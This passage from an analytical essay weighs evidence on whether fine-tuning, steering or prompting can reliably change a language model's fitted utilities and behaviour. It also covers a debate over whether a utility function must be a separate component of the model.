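More importantly, they tested the fine-tuned versions only on new portfolios in the same kind of question. When they gave the original Llama the portfolios in a more compact format, its estimated β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015. Rewording the question changed the model's apparent risk aversion almost as much as fine-tuning towards the lower target did. They report no such test for the fine-tuned versions, and leave open whether measured preferences carry over to longer reasoning or other kinds of decision.

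Researchers can also set risk preferences precisely without retraining. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) uses a probe's direction to steer agents in a lottery game. The steering controls how large a risky reward has to be before an agent takes it half the time. Researchers could set this amount anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2. But the precision comes from searching for the right steering strength within that game, so the result doesn't show that the same strength would work in another game.

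### Does the change spread to other behaviour?

The best evidence that training on one kind of answer can change quite different behaviour comes from *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned six versions of each of ten open models on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They trained each version on about 340 reactions, all written as if by someone with a particular belief about themselves, such as that they were capable or that they were incapable.

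They then gave the models a questionnaire about 96 situations, covering matters that had not come up in training, such as how the model would cope with a problem or explain an event. The share of answers that expressed the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points, from about 17%.

Wu and colleagues also tested three of the models on unrelated tasks. The "incapable" versions answered "I don't know" to factual questions more often than the "capable" versions, by 7 to 16 percentage points. When that option was unavailable, both versions answered about the same number of questions correctly, so a difference in knowledge doesn't explain the gap. Fine-tuning in general can't explain it either, because both versions were trained on reactions to the same events.

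This looks more like the chatbot with one stored evaluation than the one with two separate habits. Adding a single direction to the activations of models that had not been fine-tuned also shifted their questionnaire answers, by up to 30–60% as much as fine-tuning did.

Other effects were not as intended. Training on reactions from someone who feels unlovable increased answers about being worthless more than answers about being unlovable. The "lovable" and "unlovable" versions did not clearly differ in behaviour in the way Wu and colleagues had predicted. Contrary to prediction, models with positive beliefs accepted unfavourable divisions more often. A developer therefore can't assume that a trained change will spread only where it is wanted.

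Beliefs about oneself also differ from preferences between outcomes, and answering a factual question is very different from spending a budget. *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of agents, gives further reason for caution. It trained Gemma 4 12B on another model's recorded work on everyday tasks. The results suggest that this may not be enough to produce the intended behaviour on new tasks, even though the training examples showed the behaviour itself.

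Describing a preference in the prompt can be unreliable too. Lu, Chen and Hansen, in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), told GPT-4o to act either out of self-interest or on a mixture of self-interest and moral principle. With either instruction, GPT-4o was highly cooperative in economic games and did not respond consistently to the payoffs.

Direct changes to activations have had mixed results. The preference vector that Gilg and colleagues found changed Gemma's choices between tasks but barely affected Qwen's. One possible response is to make the change somewhere other than where the preference is read. In tests with agents that navigate a grid or shop on a website, *Represented but Not Used* (2026) combines a readout that identifies the most promising action with an edit that can act at a different layer. The readout measures how useful an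 action is for the task, not how much the model prefers an outcome.

Changing a model's utilities may not change some of its behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman found that promising models a high-utility outcome didn't improve the models' writing, so there is little reason to expect that raising an outcome's utility would make those models write better when promised it.

### Does the utility function have to be a separate component?

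A commenter in the online discussion *Does a LLM have a utility function?* argues that changing an AI system's utility function can't make the system safe unless the function is a distinct component of it. A thermostat has such a component, because its target temperature is a separate setting that its heating depends on. Fitted utilities summarise choices that billions of weights produce together, so changing the utilities doesn't guarantee a change in anything else those weights do.

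Others in the discussion point out that language models do have an explicit objective, predicting the next token. But this objective affects the weights only during training. Once a model is in use with fixed weights, editing the objective in the code would not change its behaviour.

The commenter is right that changing a fitted utility function doesn't guarantee safety, but limited control doesn't require that guarantee. Drugs that lower blood pressure prevent strokes, even though blood pressure isn't a separate part of the body. On Woodward's account, such control requires only a relation that holds reliably within some range of interventions. If fine-tuning on questionnaire answers reliably changed how a chatbot spent its aid budget, the company could use fine-tuning to control that spending without finding a utility function inside the chatbot.

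However, doctors had to count strokes as well as measure blood pressure. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack also predict death, but when researchers in a large trial in the late 1980s gave patients drugs that suppressed them, more of these patients died than patients who received a placebo. A developer who checks only that the fitted utilities have changed could similarly be wrong about how the model's behaviour has changed.

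### Which control claims each idealisation supports

A company that chose its fit only because it predicts accurately can't claim that changing the utilities will change anything else. It also has to retest the fit after each round of training, for the reason Lucas gave.

If we treat the fit as a Galilean idealisation, we can claim approximate control over the choices it describes. Buchanan and Foster can claim that they set Llama's risk aversion close to a target for portfolios presented in their original format. To extend the claim to other formats, they would have to add the effect of wording to the fit and show that the fine-tuned value stays roughly the same.

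Utility control, as Mazeika and colleagues describe it, depends on the stronger minimalist claim, because it is meant to change a model's behaviour even in untested situations. The assembly experiment doesn't yet support that claim. Evidence from Gemma supports the weaker claim that researchers can control its choices between two tasks by changing something closely related to the tasks' fitted utilities.

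With a multiple-model idealisation, a developer can claim control in each context where a test has shown that the intervention works, but the size of the effect may differ between contexts. When Wu and colleagues gave their models no role, or the role of a helpful assistant, the shift in questionnaire answers was 44–88% as large as in the role used for training. A developer who needs a particular effect in an assistant would therefore have to measure it in that role and check that the training hasn't caused unwanted changes in other roles.
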